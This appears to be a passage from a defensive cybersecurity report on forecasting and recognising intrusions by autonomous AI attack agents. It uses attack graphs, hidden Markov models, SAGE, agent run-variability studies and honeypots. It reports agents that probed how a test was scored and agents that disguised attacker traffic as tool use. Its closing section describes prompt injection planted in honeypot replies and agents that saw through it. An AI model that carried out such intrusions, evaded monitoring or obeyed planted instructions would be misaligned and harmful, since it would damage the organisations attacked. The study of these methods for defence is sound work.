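A defender usually knows which alerts have arrived, but not which step the intruder has taken. A *hidden Markov model* represents the attack stages as hidden states and the alerts as observations that depend on them. Its *transition probabilities* describe how likely each stage is to follow another, as in the Markov chain, and its *emission probabilities* describe how likely each alert is during a given stage.

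Suppose the intruder has taken e1 and one more step, and the next alert reports an unusual connection from W to F. With some invented emission probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Hidden step | Forecast after e1 | Probability of this alert during the step | Product | Probability after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| e4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

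The alert reverses the forecast. The intruder has probably taken e4, so the likeliest next step is now e5. In general, if p_i is the probability of stage i before the next step, and b_j(o) is the probability of alert o during stage j, the updated probability of stage j is proportional to

b_j(o) × Σ_i p_i × a_ij.

Repeating this for each alert tracks the attack as it progresses. Another standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the most probable series of stages behind a series of alerts.

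*Attack Prediction using Hidden Markov Model* (2021) describes an earlier system for cloud services that reportedly warned of severe attacks 39 minutes before the attack phase. But the lead time depends on the attacker's pace, and an agent as fast as JadePuffer would leave much less warning.

Alerts from overlapping attacks are a harder test, because an intruder can hide one attack among the traces of another. In *Architectures for Detecting Interleaved Multi-stage Network Attacks Using Hidden Markov Models*, Shawly, Elghariani and colleagues (2018) changed the times and addresses of alerts from two recorded attacks in the widely used data set from 2000 so that the attacks overlapped. Each attack had five stages, from scanning for machines to flooding a target with traffic. They used a separate hidden Markov model for each attack.

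They compared two designs. In one, both models received every alert, and a model returned to the first stage whenever an alert didn't belong to its attack. When the alerts were most thoroughly mixed, this design assigned 77 percent of them to the wrong stage and recognised only one of the five stages in each attack. The other design separated the alerts by address before passing them to the models. It assigned 22 percent to the wrong stage and recognised at least four stages in each attack.

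The better result depends on Shawly and colleagues' assumption that the alerts were separated without errors. Separating alerts by address fails when an intruder changes address, so the experiment leaves out much of the difficulty. Even with perfect separation, the model barely registered the break-in stage of one attack, because the sensor raised too few alerts about it.

### How SAGE learns from alerts

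A Markov chain's forecast also depends only on the current step, so it is the same after a scan at the start of an attack as after a scan midway. The early scan usually means that the intruder is looking around, while the later one suggests that the intruder has already got in somewhere and is moving on to other systems.

*SAGE* (Nadeem, Verwer and Yang, 2021) presents a program that keeps more of the context. The program draws attack graphs directly from alerts, without a list of flaws or a map of the network. Its main test used alerts from a 2018 competition in which six student teams spent nine hours attacking the network of a fictional car company. Suricata, an open-source network sensor, recorded the alerts.

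A longer account, *Alert-driven Attack Graph Generation using S-PDFA* (Nadeem, Verwer and colleagues, 2022), defines each stage of the process. Adding up its figures for the six teams shows how the volume shrinks:

| Stage | What SAGE does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Reads the raw alerts | 330,270 alerts |
| Filtering | Drops identical alerts less than a second apart | 71,126 alerts |
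| Grouping | Combines bursts of alerts into episodes | 3,943 episodes |
| Ordering | Puts episodes in order and separates the attempts | 536 sequences |
| Drawing | Learns a model and draws graphs from it | 93 graphs |

An *episode* stands for one action by an attacker. SAGE assigns every alert to an attack stage, such as service discovery or data theft, and gives the stage a low, medium or high severity. It then counts the alerts for each stage in 150-second windows. An episode starts when the count begins to rise and ends when it has fallen again. SAGE records each episode's start, end, stage and most frequently targeted service.

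Next, SAGE lists the episodes for each attacker-victim pair chronologically. It splits the list wherever a low-severity episode follows a high-severity one, because this probably marks a new attempt.

SAGE learns an *automaton* from these sequences, which is a set of states connected by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with a stage, a service and a probability. The automaton is *suffix-based*, meaning that it works from the end of an attack towards its beginning. Severe steps are rare and usually come last, so starting from them keeps them from being lost among thousands of scans.

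To learn the automaton, SAGE starts with a tree that contains every reversed sequence, then merges states unless the data give enough evidence that different steps led up to them. If some attackers stole data after running code on a server, and others stole it after gaining higher privileges, the automaton can keep two states for the theft, while a Markov chain would have one.

Finally, SAGE runs the sequences through the automaton to label each episode with its state, and draws one graph for each victim and objective. The competition had 19 victims and 70 objectives, so there could have been 1,330 graphs. SAGE produced only 93, because many combinations never occurred and it merges variants of the same objective. The whole process took 1.65 minutes, half of it spent loading the alerts. Learning the automaton took less than half a second.

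The small number of graphs doesn't show that they are correct. Apart from the attackers' addresses, the researchers had no record of what the teams did, but they could compare some graphs with the teams' own reports. For example, three teams reported stealing credentials from a chat application, and the graph for that server shows data theft by the same three teams.

Nadeem and colleagues also measured how well the automaton predicts sequences it has not seen, using *perplexity*. For N sequences x_i with probabilities P(x_i), perplexity is

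2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ P(x_i)).

A perplexity of 10,000 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10,000 equally likely sequences. SAGE's automaton had a perplexity of 9,885 on new sequences, against 11,618 for a Markov chain, so remembering context lowered perplexity by about 15 percent. The automaton's perplexity was about four times lower, at 2,398, on the sequences it had learned from, which suggests that much of what it learned applied only to those sequences.

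Lateral movement is as hard for SAGE to handle as it is for a correlator that compares addresses. SAGE groups episodes by pairs of addresses, so it would put e1 and e3 in separate sequences, neither containing the whole chain. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when attackers divide the work among several machines. SAGE would need a correlator to join such sequences first.

### Running the automaton forwards

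SAGE's automaton can estimate what probably came before a theft, but a defender wants to know whether a theft will come next. In *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs*, Băbălău and Nadeem (2024) therefore reverse the automaton's arrows. They calculate each arrow's new probability by dividing the number of times attackers took it by the number of times attackers reached the state it now leaves.

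Suppose 80 intrusions went through the credential and 20 through F, and all were already joined into whole chains. The state for e1 would have a count of 100. Of these, 80 lead to e2, so the reversed automaton would forecast e2 with probability 0.8, as the Markov chain does. With the original eight and two intrusions, SAGE's settings would not merge the route through F with anything else, because they leave out states that occur five times or fewer. SAGE later restores rare severe states to its graphs, but two intrusions are too few to give them useful probabilities.

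After the reversal, one series of observed actions can match several paths. The program follows all of them, calculates the probability of each, and adds up the probabilities of the paths that lead to the same next action. Băbălău and Nadeem tried three ways of matching. The strictest requires the same stage and service, while a looser one requires only the same stage. The third, a hybrid, tries these two first, and if neither finds a match, it follows the arrow that past attackers took most often.

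They tested the forecasts on the 2018 competition data. A forecast counted as correct if the true attack stage was among the program's three likeliest answers. The results, in percent, were:

| Method | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Unseen sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 59.3 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 37.1 | 26.9 |
| Most frequent next action | 85.5 | 18.5 | 2.8 | 50.0 | 39.2 |
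| Ordinary forward automaton | 86.7 | 48.1 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.3 |
| Reversed, same stage and service | 72.3 | 44.4 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 50.5 |
| Reversed, same stage | 87.6 | 50.9 | 57.4 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Reversed, hybrid | 88.2 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 67.9 | 67.3 |

Băbălău and Nadeem report a 57 percent improvement for the hybrid, but they compare it with the average of the three baselines, one of which guesses at random. The hybrid beats the best baseline, an automaton that learns the sequences forwards, by about five percentage points, and by less than one for high-severity actions. The largest gain is on unseen sequences, but the test had only 19 of them, so the difference is about two sequences.

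The table supports a more modest conclusion, that context matters a great deal for predicting severe steps but reading the sequences backwards adds little. A Markov chain, which predicts the action that most often follows the current one, found only 3 percent of the severe steps.

Six analysts at a commercial security centre also tried the graphs. When they saw a series of scans against a server, they recommended checking its open ports and installing updates. After learning that the program forecast data tampering with a probability of 87.5 percent, they recommended isolating the server. The higher the stated probability, the more willing they were to act. It therefore matters whether forecasts of 87.5 percent come true about that often, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

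The new version relearns its automaton each time it runs, which is once an hour by default. That may not be often enough against a fast agent. Learning takes under half a second and a hybrid forecast takes about a hundredth of a second, so a company could run it much more often if the alerts arrive promptly.

Later work has focused more on keeping such models current. In their 2026 review, Agiollo and colleagues found that most methods that build graphs from alerts still use the graphs mainly to correlate alerts. The 2024 version of SAGE completes only the first half of the continuous cycle they propose, because it learns from new alerts but does not change what the sensors look for.

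### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts based on past attacks assume that future attackers will resemble past ones. Researchers can test this assumption by training a model on some attackers and testing it on others. Băbălău and Nadeem instead divided the sequences into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four, so the training and test data could come from the same team attacking the same network.

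A stricter test would probably give lower scores. All six teams had the same task and network, but Nadeem and colleagues found 17 objectives that only one team reached. When several teams reached the same objective, their paths were very different. These differences help in recognising a returning team, but they make one team's history a poor guide to another team's next step. The teams also changed with experience, taking a shorter path 84.5 percent of the time when they returned to an objective they had already reached.

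Networks also differ. Teams in the 2017 competition, which targeted a fictional election system, stole data through a service that the 2018 teams never scanned. A company that trains a model on intrusions into other networks may therefore get predictions of steps that are impossible on its own.

The models also need past examples of rare, severe steps. A company can count how often each known step appears in its records, but it can't tell how many steps were never recorded. Defenders most need to predict the more serious actions, but because these are rarer, the hybrid method correctly predicted only 55 to 58 percent of them, compared with 88 percent of low-severity actions.

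The assumption that alerts are reliable is easier to test, because researchers can delete or alter some alerts and compare the results. SAGE is sensitive to such changes. Mouwen, Verwer and Nadeem (2022), in *Robust Attack Graph Generation*, explain that new alerts must follow a path in the automaton exactly, so one missing alert can prevent a match. They instead look for the path that fits best. In their worked example, a match adds 4 points, a wrong step subtracts 4, and a missing or extra step subtracts 2.

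Suppose the automaton contains e1, e2, e3, but the sensor on W misses e2. The observed sequence e1, e3 then scores 4 − 2 + 4 = 6. The best possible score for two steps is 8 and the worst is −8, so the normalised score is (6 + 8) / 16 = 0.875. The program can infer that e2 probably happened.

In tests on the competition data, this method recovered the original path every time the researchers removed or added one or two steps, and 94 percent of the time when they swapped two neighbouring steps. They made these changes to paths that were already in the automaton, so the tests do not show whether the method can recognise a new attack.

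Mouwen and colleagues also retrain the automaton on the repaired sequences, which reduced it from 256 states to about 131 and improved its average fit from 0.656 to 0.706. Retraining uses only the matched steps, so if an intruder attacked F, gave up and then used the credential, the sequence e1, e4, e2, e3 could become e1, e2, e3. The model would be simpler but would lose the evidence that intruders sometimes try F first.

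Repair is also impossible if a step has always gone unrecorded. If the company had never had a sensor for e2, eight of its ten past intrusions would appear in the records as e1, e3. The model would then forecast e3 with probability 0.8 after e1, and nobody would know to protect the credential.

All the competition data came from human teams, although some seem to have used scripts. Two teams, for instance, each attacked a pair of login servers with the same steps at the same times. The published accuracy figures therefore apply to people and the tools they ran, not to autonomous agents.

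## Why learned behaviour is hard to model

An autonomous agent chooses each action using a *policy*, a rule that maps what it has seen so far to its next action. The policy comes from training a language model rather than being written by hand, and the harness adds instructions and tools. A sequence model fitted to human teams may therefore do badly on an agent even if every step is familiar.

The difference is clearest when a step fails. Suppose an intruder has taken e1, but e2 fails because the company has locked the credential file on W.

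| Intruder | What happens when e2 fails | What happens on the next network |
|---|---|---|
| Script | It stops or follows a branch that its author wrote for this case | The same again |
| Human team with habits | The team usually falls back on methods that have worked before | Mostly the same methods, in an order that changes slowly with experience |
| Agent with a learned policy | It picks an action in light of the error message and everything else in its record | The order may differ, even from the agent's last run on the same network |

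*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts older agents, which relied on predefined rules, with agents built on language models, which can adapt to new situations without extensive retraining.

The probability that an agent takes action a next is π(a | h), where π is the policy and h is the history of instructions, actions and results so far. A Markov chain replaces h with the last recorded step, so it cannot represent a failed attempt to read a file or the wording of an error message. The history can also include the agent's encounters with defences. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), the attacking agent records its attempt, revises actions that failed, and may abandon a machine that it takes to be a decoy.

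In the company's records, eight of ten intruders went from e1 to e2 and two went to e4. Suppose one agent was behind all ten intrusions, with a simple policy of using the credential if the file is readable (e2) and otherwise attacking F (e4). The file was readable eight times out of ten, so the Markov chain's forecast of 0.8 for e2 mostly reflects how often the file was readable. If the company then locks the file permanently, the agent will attack F every time, even though its policy hasn't changed.

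Statisticians use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later handles. In this example, the defender caused the shift by acting on the forecast.

Many people conclude from such cases that models of past attacks will miss agents. The argument has three premises:

1. A model fitted to past sequences recognises only sequences that resemble them.
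2. An agent's sequences vary between runs, between targets and between versions of the underlying language model.
3. Defenders lack representative samples of those sequences.

Even if all three are true, the conclusion follows only if agents vary in the features the model compares. For example, if an agent changes its commands every time but always reads a credential before logging in, a model of stages will catch it even though a model of commands will not.

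### What a fitted model can recognise

The premise about resemblance is plainly true of signatures. Neural networks that learn from sequences of traffic or log entries are supposed to do better, and researchers have published such networks since at least 2016. But Feng and Sakurai (2025), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, conclude that after more than two decades of work, neural-network detectors still face significant challenges in practical use.

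How similar two attacks are to a sequence model depends on how the analyst describes their steps. Suppose one intruder takes steps e1, e2 and e3, while another takes e1, fails at e2, and continues with e4 and e5. The only completed step they share is e1. Their ATT&CK tactics are nearly the same, though, because both intruders get in, look for a credential and move to another machine. A model trained on the tactics of only the first intruder would probably recognise the second.

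The coarser description also fits more legitimate work, which brings back the base-rate problem. An administrator who logs in to W, opens a configuration file and connects to D also produces a login, a credential read and a connection to another machine. Requiring fewer details therefore helps a model catch unfamiliar attacks but causes more false alarms. Agents make this trade-off worse to the extent that their behaviour varies at the coarse level too.

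Anomaly detectors don't need examples of past attacks, so a new order of steps can't defeat them. They can still miss an attack whose activity looks normal.

### How much agents vary from run to run

The most direct evidence comes from *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), which ran four language models 100 times each against the same machine, with the same harness and instructions. The machine had a web shop with a known kind of flaw, a remote login service with a weak password, and a file-transfer service that let anyone read a file of credentials. After each action, the model labelled the phase it was in, such as reconnaissance or exploiting the web service. Erdem counted how many different sequences of phases each model produced.

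| Model | Different sequences in 100 runs | Usual first target | Runs that broke into all three services |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | File transfer (82%) | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 69 | File transfer (63%) | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | Web shop (90%) | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | Web shop (67%) | 61 |

The figure for Claude is not comparable with the others. Erdem's harness accidentally ran Claude at a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, which should have increased the variety. An overload at Anthropic also cut 39 of Claude's runs short, and 32 of those were nearly identical because they ended almost immediately.

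A defender who had recorded all 100 runs of GPT-4o-mini would probably not have seen the exact sequence of the next run. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard rule of thumb, takes the share of observations that occurred exactly once as the probability that the next one is new. The 100 runs produced 98 different sequences, at least 96 of which occurred once, so the probability that the 101st would be new is about 96 percent. For Gemini, the estimate is at most 47 percent.

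But exact matching is a harsh test, because two runs count as different if one spends a single extra action in some phase. GPT-4o-mini's runs had more chances to differ because they averaged 24 actions, close to the limit of 25. The harness also affected the results. Its instructions listed the phases in a recommended order, and it prompted a model to move on after three actions in the same exploitation phase. A criminal might use a harness that does neither, or one that guides the model in a different way.

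*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, describes a less strict measure. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches two sequences until they line up as closely as possible, so an extra action changes the result only slightly. Researchers designed the measure to compare an agent's reasoning across repeated runs. A victim can't observe that reasoning, but applying the measure to phases or alerts would give a better estimate of how much variation a defender faces.

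Erdem's runs were regular in some ways. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file-transfer service first in 82 of 100 runs, although its instructions put the web service first. For every model, the first successful exploit came after an average of four to six actions, roughly 15 to 30 seconds into the run. Claude's successful runs hardly differed in the first nine actions but diverged at the thirteenth, when the model was choosing what to do after breaking in. GPT-4o-mini's commands began to diverge at the fourth action.

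Erdem infers that detecting the transition from one phase to another may be more reliable than detecting particular commands, but the transitions also vary. After attacking the login service, GPT-4o-mini explored the machine next 42 percent of the time, attacked the same service again 31 percent of the time, and turned to the file-transfer service 17 percent of the time. Claude always explored the machine next. Erdem did not build a detector to test this, and all four models were small or old by the standards of 2026.

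The same language model may also behave differently if its operator changes how much history the harness keeps. In the experiment, two models found a password on the file-transfer service and tried it on the login service, Qwen in 57 percent of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49 percent. Claude and Gemini never did. The harness kept the whole history for Qwen but only the last ten messages for the other three, and a model can't reuse a password that has dropped out of its record. GPT-4o-mini had the same short record as Claude and Gemini, so memory isn't the whole explanation. The order of the attack probably mattered as well, since Claude and Gemini attacked the login service before they had seen any password.

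### New targets and new versions

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated company network of 11 machines, using six versions that differed only in the machines' addresses. Agents that needed training learned on five versions, and all the agents were then tested on the sixth. Some agents had learned by trial and error in the simulator, with the addresses built into their policies, and these did much worse on the sixth version. Agents built on language models had the highest success rate there, although they sometimes got stuck repeating an action that the simulator had already rejected.

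A learned policy is not always flexible. An agent that has learned to go through one address will either repeat a routine that defenders can recognise or fail when the address changes. Language models are harder to forecast because they react to what a machine does on the network, whatever its address. The experiment shows that these agents cope with new addresses, but it provides little evidence of how their sequences of actions differ from one company's network to another's, because it didn't vary the network's layout.

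The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on replica networks known as cyber ranges. In these tests, a newer checkpoint, or later state, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that they also get steadily further as the computing budget for each attempt grows.

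These are counts of successes and completed steps. A successful run must differ somewhere from a failed one, but the counts don't show whether the agent took steps in a different order or got further along the same route. The claim that agents vary is therefore well supported for exact sequences from one run to the next, but the evidence is indirect for targets and versions, and mixed for coarse stages.

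### How few samples defenders have

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most used Claude to prepare attacks, and 69 percent used it to develop malware or other capabilities. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which made up 0.7 percent of recorded activity. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, so the true share may be different. A forecasting model needs examples from inside networks, but even a large model provider has few, and a single company that relies on its own SIEM will usually have none.

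Public reports of attacks don't fill the gap. *FragBench* (2026) catalogues 24 real campaigns that likely involved language models. The attacker's use of a model was directly observed in 13, supported by indirect evidence in five, and unconfirmed in six. The researchers recreated the campaigns by writing prompts for a language model of their own, so the results show how that model carries out those prompts, which may differ from how the original attacks went.

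Many of the logs researchers use to train and test detectors come from scripted attacks. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) uses records from eight synthetic company networks, in which attack steps start at known times while simulated users keep working. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that many public data sets cover too few kinds of attack or label them too loosely. It therefore introduced 25 new scenarios, for which researchers followed documented attack steps on machines with no other active users. Scripting makes it easy to label every log entry correctly, but it also means that no attack in the data changes course because something failed. A model of agents would most need to learn that behaviour.

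A company that records an attack by an agent may still not know which model and harness the agent used. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr et al., 2026) mentions a campaign in which investigators could identify both only because the attacker had accidentally exposed the session logs. The paper attributes part of an agent's behaviour to its surroundings, earlier context and random sampling, and part to lasting tendencies of the model and harness. A defender with only one recorded attack can't separate the two, and so can't tell which behaviour will recur.

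### Steps that every attacker needs

The argument for attack graphs is that an agent may choose freely, but only among steps whose conditions hold. For example, the simulated network that Ondřej and colleagues used has 1,034 possible actions, but they assume that only 10 to 100 are available at a typical moment. An agent can act only on machines and services it has discovered, and the firewall blocks many connections.

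On the example network the constraint is much tighter. When the agent fails at e2, the only other step towards D is e4, so it has to attack F if it continues towards D. The forecast gave e4 a probability of only 0.2, and a company that followed it would have left F for later. The attack graph contains e4 no matter how rarely anyone used it. The company can combine the two by deleting e2 from the forecast once it knows that e2 is impossible, then rescaling what is left, which raises e4 from 0.2 to 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.

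This works only if somebody notices the failure at e2 and the graph has no missing routes. AISI gives an example of a route that a graph might lack. When it used language models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, one model found that an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data by chaining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but found it unintuitive, and they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The search cost less than £150 in model usage. An intruder could pay for the same search, but a defender can run it first and add the route to the graph.

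A related objection is that agents mostly use techniques that sensors can already detect. According to TechTarget, less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted actions in Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which drew on Anthropic's data, involved uncommon techniques. One explanation, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is that the technology of the target machine determines which techniques work on it, whether the attacker is a person or an agent. Guru and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They could map all 13,873 actions in their data to ATT&CK, but they built the data by extracting ATT&CK techniques from summaries, so an action without a matching technique might not have been recorded.

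Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that the data behind the finding are from 2025 and predate the latest models. Verizon wrote in the report that its assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

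Even so, familiar techniques don't help a sequence model if their order is new. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, and dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk each used about as many. GTG-1002 was far more dangerous because of how its harness joined the techniques. ATT&CK has no entry for an agent's decision to change route mid-attack.

### Failed attempts and imitation of normal activity

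An agent that explores also fails, and its failures leave evidence. Blind repetition, which Ondřej and colleagues observed in agents built on language models, is easy to spot on a real network. The amount of evidence varies widely between agents. In Erdem's runs, 7.2 percent of GPT-4o-mini's commands ended in an error, or between one and two errors per run, compared with 0.8 percent for Gemini, or about one error in every eight runs. Some failures never reach the target, for example when the harness refuses to run a command.

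Failures are also informative because legitimate software rarely responds to a failure by trying something different. W's own software may retry a connection to D a hundred times after a fault, always in the same way. If a read of the credential file on W fails and W connects to F for the first time within a minute, the two events together are much better evidence of an agent than either alone. To detect this sequence, a company has to log failed reads, which many leave out to save space.

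The opposite problem is *mimicry*, in which an intruder makes its activity resemble what is normal on the network. Mimicry threatens anomaly detectors most, because they rely only on departures from normal activity. Erdem cites work in which attacking agents disguised traffic to their operator as ordinary tool use. Guru and colleagues found that the accounts with the highest risk scores often looked ordinary in the kind and number of techniques they used.

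An intruder can imitate normal behaviour only as far as its goal allows. An agent on W can make each query to D look like one from the web software, but it still has to query D to get the customer records. It must first find out what normal queries look like, by reading more files or waiting, and then it must work slowly. Suppose D holds a million records, a normal query returns ten of them, and W makes 5,000 queries a day. Copying everything takes 100,000 normal-looking queries, or 200 days if the agent adds no more than 10 percent to the daily traffic.

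An intruder who wants only one record needs only one query, and no anomaly detector will flag it. Mimicry doesn't change the causal links in a provenance graph, however. Even if a query looks normal, the log still shows that a shell sent it, unless the agent has taken over the web server's own process. A company that worries about mimicry should rely less on how events look and more on where they came from and how much they add up to.

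### Collecting traces in a replica network

Defenders can also produce the missing samples by running agents in a copy of their own network and recording the telemetry. Erdem has published all 400 logs, and running another hundred attacks on a small target takes hours. In a replica, unlike in a real attack, the defender can lock the credential file and run the agent again to see what it does, which separates the agent's policy from the circumstances of past attacks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the attacking agent gets an entry point and objectives but no script, while other agents defend the network and change it during the attack.

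How much a defender can learn from the replica depends on the level of description. After a hundred runs of GPT-4o-mini, the next run still had about a 96 percent chance of producing an exact sequence not seen before. But the same runs contain roughly 2,300 transitions between phases, and six phases allow only 36 possible transitions, so there is enough data to estimate most of the common ones well. The replica is therefore much more useful for fitting a coarse model of one agent than for cataloguing attacks.

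A forecast learned from one agent's attacks may not fit another's. To generate training attacks, a defender has to choose a language model, a harness, a set of instructions and a budget, and real attackers may choose others. Erdem's four language models already split into two groups by their first target, and averaging the groups would give a forecast that fits neither. Defenders would do better to keep a separate forecasting model for each kind of agent, include several harnesses, and test the forecasts on an agent left out of the training data. They would also have reason to run the attacks again whenever a new version of a popular language model is released.

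A replica also usually lacks a real network's forgotten passwords, half-finished projects and thousands of unpredictable employees. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's warning that its own results don't show how agents would perform against defended company systems. Still, defenders can do more about the lack of samples than about the other premises, and replica runs are probably a better basis for a forecast than logs of student teams from 2018.

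### Choosing which route to watch

A defender who can't forecast the agent's choice can try to limit the damage from the worst choice. Suppose e1 has succeeded and the company has one analyst, who can closely watch either the route through the credential or the one through F. The intruder always fails on the watched route. If unwatched, the credential route succeeds with probability 0.72 and the F route with probability 0.15. The intruder picks one route without knowing which the analyst is watching. The table gives the intruder's chance of reaching D.

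| | Intruder uses the credential | Intruder goes through F |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst watches the credential route | 0 | 0.15 |
| Analyst watches the route through F | 0.72 | 0 |

According to the forecast, the best defence is to watch the credential route all the time. If intruders keep to their old habits and only 20 percent go through F, they reach D with probability 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. An attacker who adapts will learn that the credential route is hopeless, always go through F, and reach D with probability 0.15.

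The analyst can do slightly better by choosing at random which route to watch. If the analyst watches the credential route with probability q, an intruder succeeds with probability 0.72 × (1 − q) on that route and 0.15 × q through F. These probabilities are equal, at about 0.124, when q = 0.72 / 0.87, or about 0.83. The intruder then can't gain by preferring one route.

Watching at random only slightly reduces the probability that intruders who adapt will succeed, from 0.15 to 0.124. It also raises the probability for intruders who keep to their old habits to 0.124, four times as high as before. Watching at random is therefore better overall only if more than about 78 percent of intruders adapt.

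The calculation also assumes that the intruder gets one try, but an agent that turns to e4 after failing at e2 gets two. If the analyst keeps watching the same route and a block doesn't end the intrusion, the agent always ends up on the open route. It then reaches D with probability 0.15 if the analyst always watches the credential, and 0.83 × 0.15 + 0.17 × 0.72 ≈ 0.25 if the analyst chooses at random. Against a persistent agent, choosing at random is therefore worse than always watching the credential. The same is true if the agent can tell which route the analyst is watching before it chooses its own.

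The company's response to the first block therefore matters more than how it divides its attention. If it removes the agent from W immediately, the agent has only one try and the original calculation holds. If the analyst switches to F in time, the agent doesn't get through. Software may have to make that switch when the agent is as fast as JadePuffer.

Two other assumptions favour the defender. The first is that a watch stops every attempt. If it stops only 80 percent, the best strategy is to watch the credential route 99 percent of the time, and being unpredictable gains almost nothing. The second is that the company knows the figures 0.72 and 0.15, which it rarely will. Fixing the flaw on F or removing the credential from W would help against both habitual and adaptive intruders, and nobody would have to predict what the agent will do.

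### Goals that the defender did not expect

So far, the agent's goal has always been to reach D. The company assumed this because D holds the customer records. But an agent's goal depends on its instructions and how it interprets them, and the company has seen neither. An agent might be looking for computing power, file storage, or information that nobody at the company considers secret. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents were apparently trying to find out how a test they were taking was scored.

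Suppose the agent wants a document on F. Its chain ends at e4, and its chance of success from the start is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Removing the credential from W was the best repair for protecting D, but it doesn't change this chance. An analyst who always watches the credential route doesn't reduce it either.

The same error affects the other methods. A program that searches an attack graph backwards from D drops every step that doesn't lead there. A correlator that ranks alerts by the importance of the target puts F near the bottom. A model like SAGE, which learns from the most severe steps backwards, needs somebody to decide in advance which steps are severe. Replica runs have the same weakness if every run has the same objective. Ondřej and colleagues point out that attack agents trained with fixed goals overfit, so what they learn works only for those goals. A detector fitted to these agents'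 traces could easily have the same problem.

Defenders can rely less on guessing the agent's goal. They can build an attack graph forwards from the internet without assuming a goal, and it will list everything an intruder could gain. On the example network, that is code on W, the credential, control of F and access to D. The company can then ask the owner of each machine what harm somebody could do with it. It can also raise alerts on steps that are useful for almost any purpose, such as reading a credential that belongs to another program. That rule would catch an agent at e2 whether or not it wanted the customer records, but it would miss the agent that goes straight from W to F for the document. To catch that agent, the company needs a sensor on F, which it had considered less important.

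## Recognising an agent from the traces it leaves

A company can use what it knows about an agent's habits only if it can recognise the agent. That involves three separate questions: whether some activity is an attack, whether an agent is behind it, and which model and harness make up that agent. Evidence on one question often doesn't answer the others, as these cases on the example network show.

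| What the company finds | What it suggests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody logs in to D from F with W's credential | An attack | Whether a person, a script or an agent did it |
| A read of the credential file fails on W, and two seconds later W opens an unusual connection to F | An agent | Whether the agent belongs to an intruder or to the company |
| The text in a request resembles one model's writing | That model | Who runs it, and why |

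Companies run so many agents themselves that finding one is weak evidence of an attack. Sophos counted the machines on which its software blocked activity started by an AI agent during one week in June 2026. Credential access accounted for 56.2 percent of those machines, although most of the agents were presumably doing ordinary work.

### Speed, rhythm and planted messages

Speed is the easiest clue to measure. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe one of the first honeypots for agents, a fake login server at ten internet addresses. In their own tests, agents built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. But most of the automated programs that attacked the public server were just as fast. A quick reply therefore suggests that the attacker isn't a person, but it doesn't distinguish an agent from a script.

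To rule out scripts, Reworr and Volkov used *prompt injection*, which means planting text meant to change what a language model does. The server's replies included an instruction for any language model to run an extra, harmless command. A script would ignore it, and a person might follow it but would need time to read it. In about three months the server recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of which looked like possible agents. One had a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, so they suspected it was a person.

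Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16,629,593 interactions up to December 2025. Fourteen of these passed the test with the planted message, and they came from only seven addresses. Three of the fourteen also passed the timing test.

The base-rate problem is severe because there was only roughly one possible agent per million attempts. A timing rule that wrongly flagged one script in 100,000 would have produced about 80 false detections in the original trial and at most eight real ones. Reworr and Volkov did not publish an error rate for their timing rule.

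The low count may mean that few agents attacked the server, or that many ignored the message. Newer agents may respond to such messages but recognise them as injections. When Pasquini and colleagues planted a request for the model's name in a decoy, the agents sent 27 replies over 30 runs, but none contained a true name. After leaving out the runs in which an agent had read the word "trap" in the laboratory server's name, the researchers found that the agent recognised the injection in all 21 remaining runs, and in 12 it concluded from this that the server was a decoy. The Japanese-language @IT article *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* reports that direct prompt injection also failed in all eight attempts against ARTEX, the framework that the FBI had warned about.

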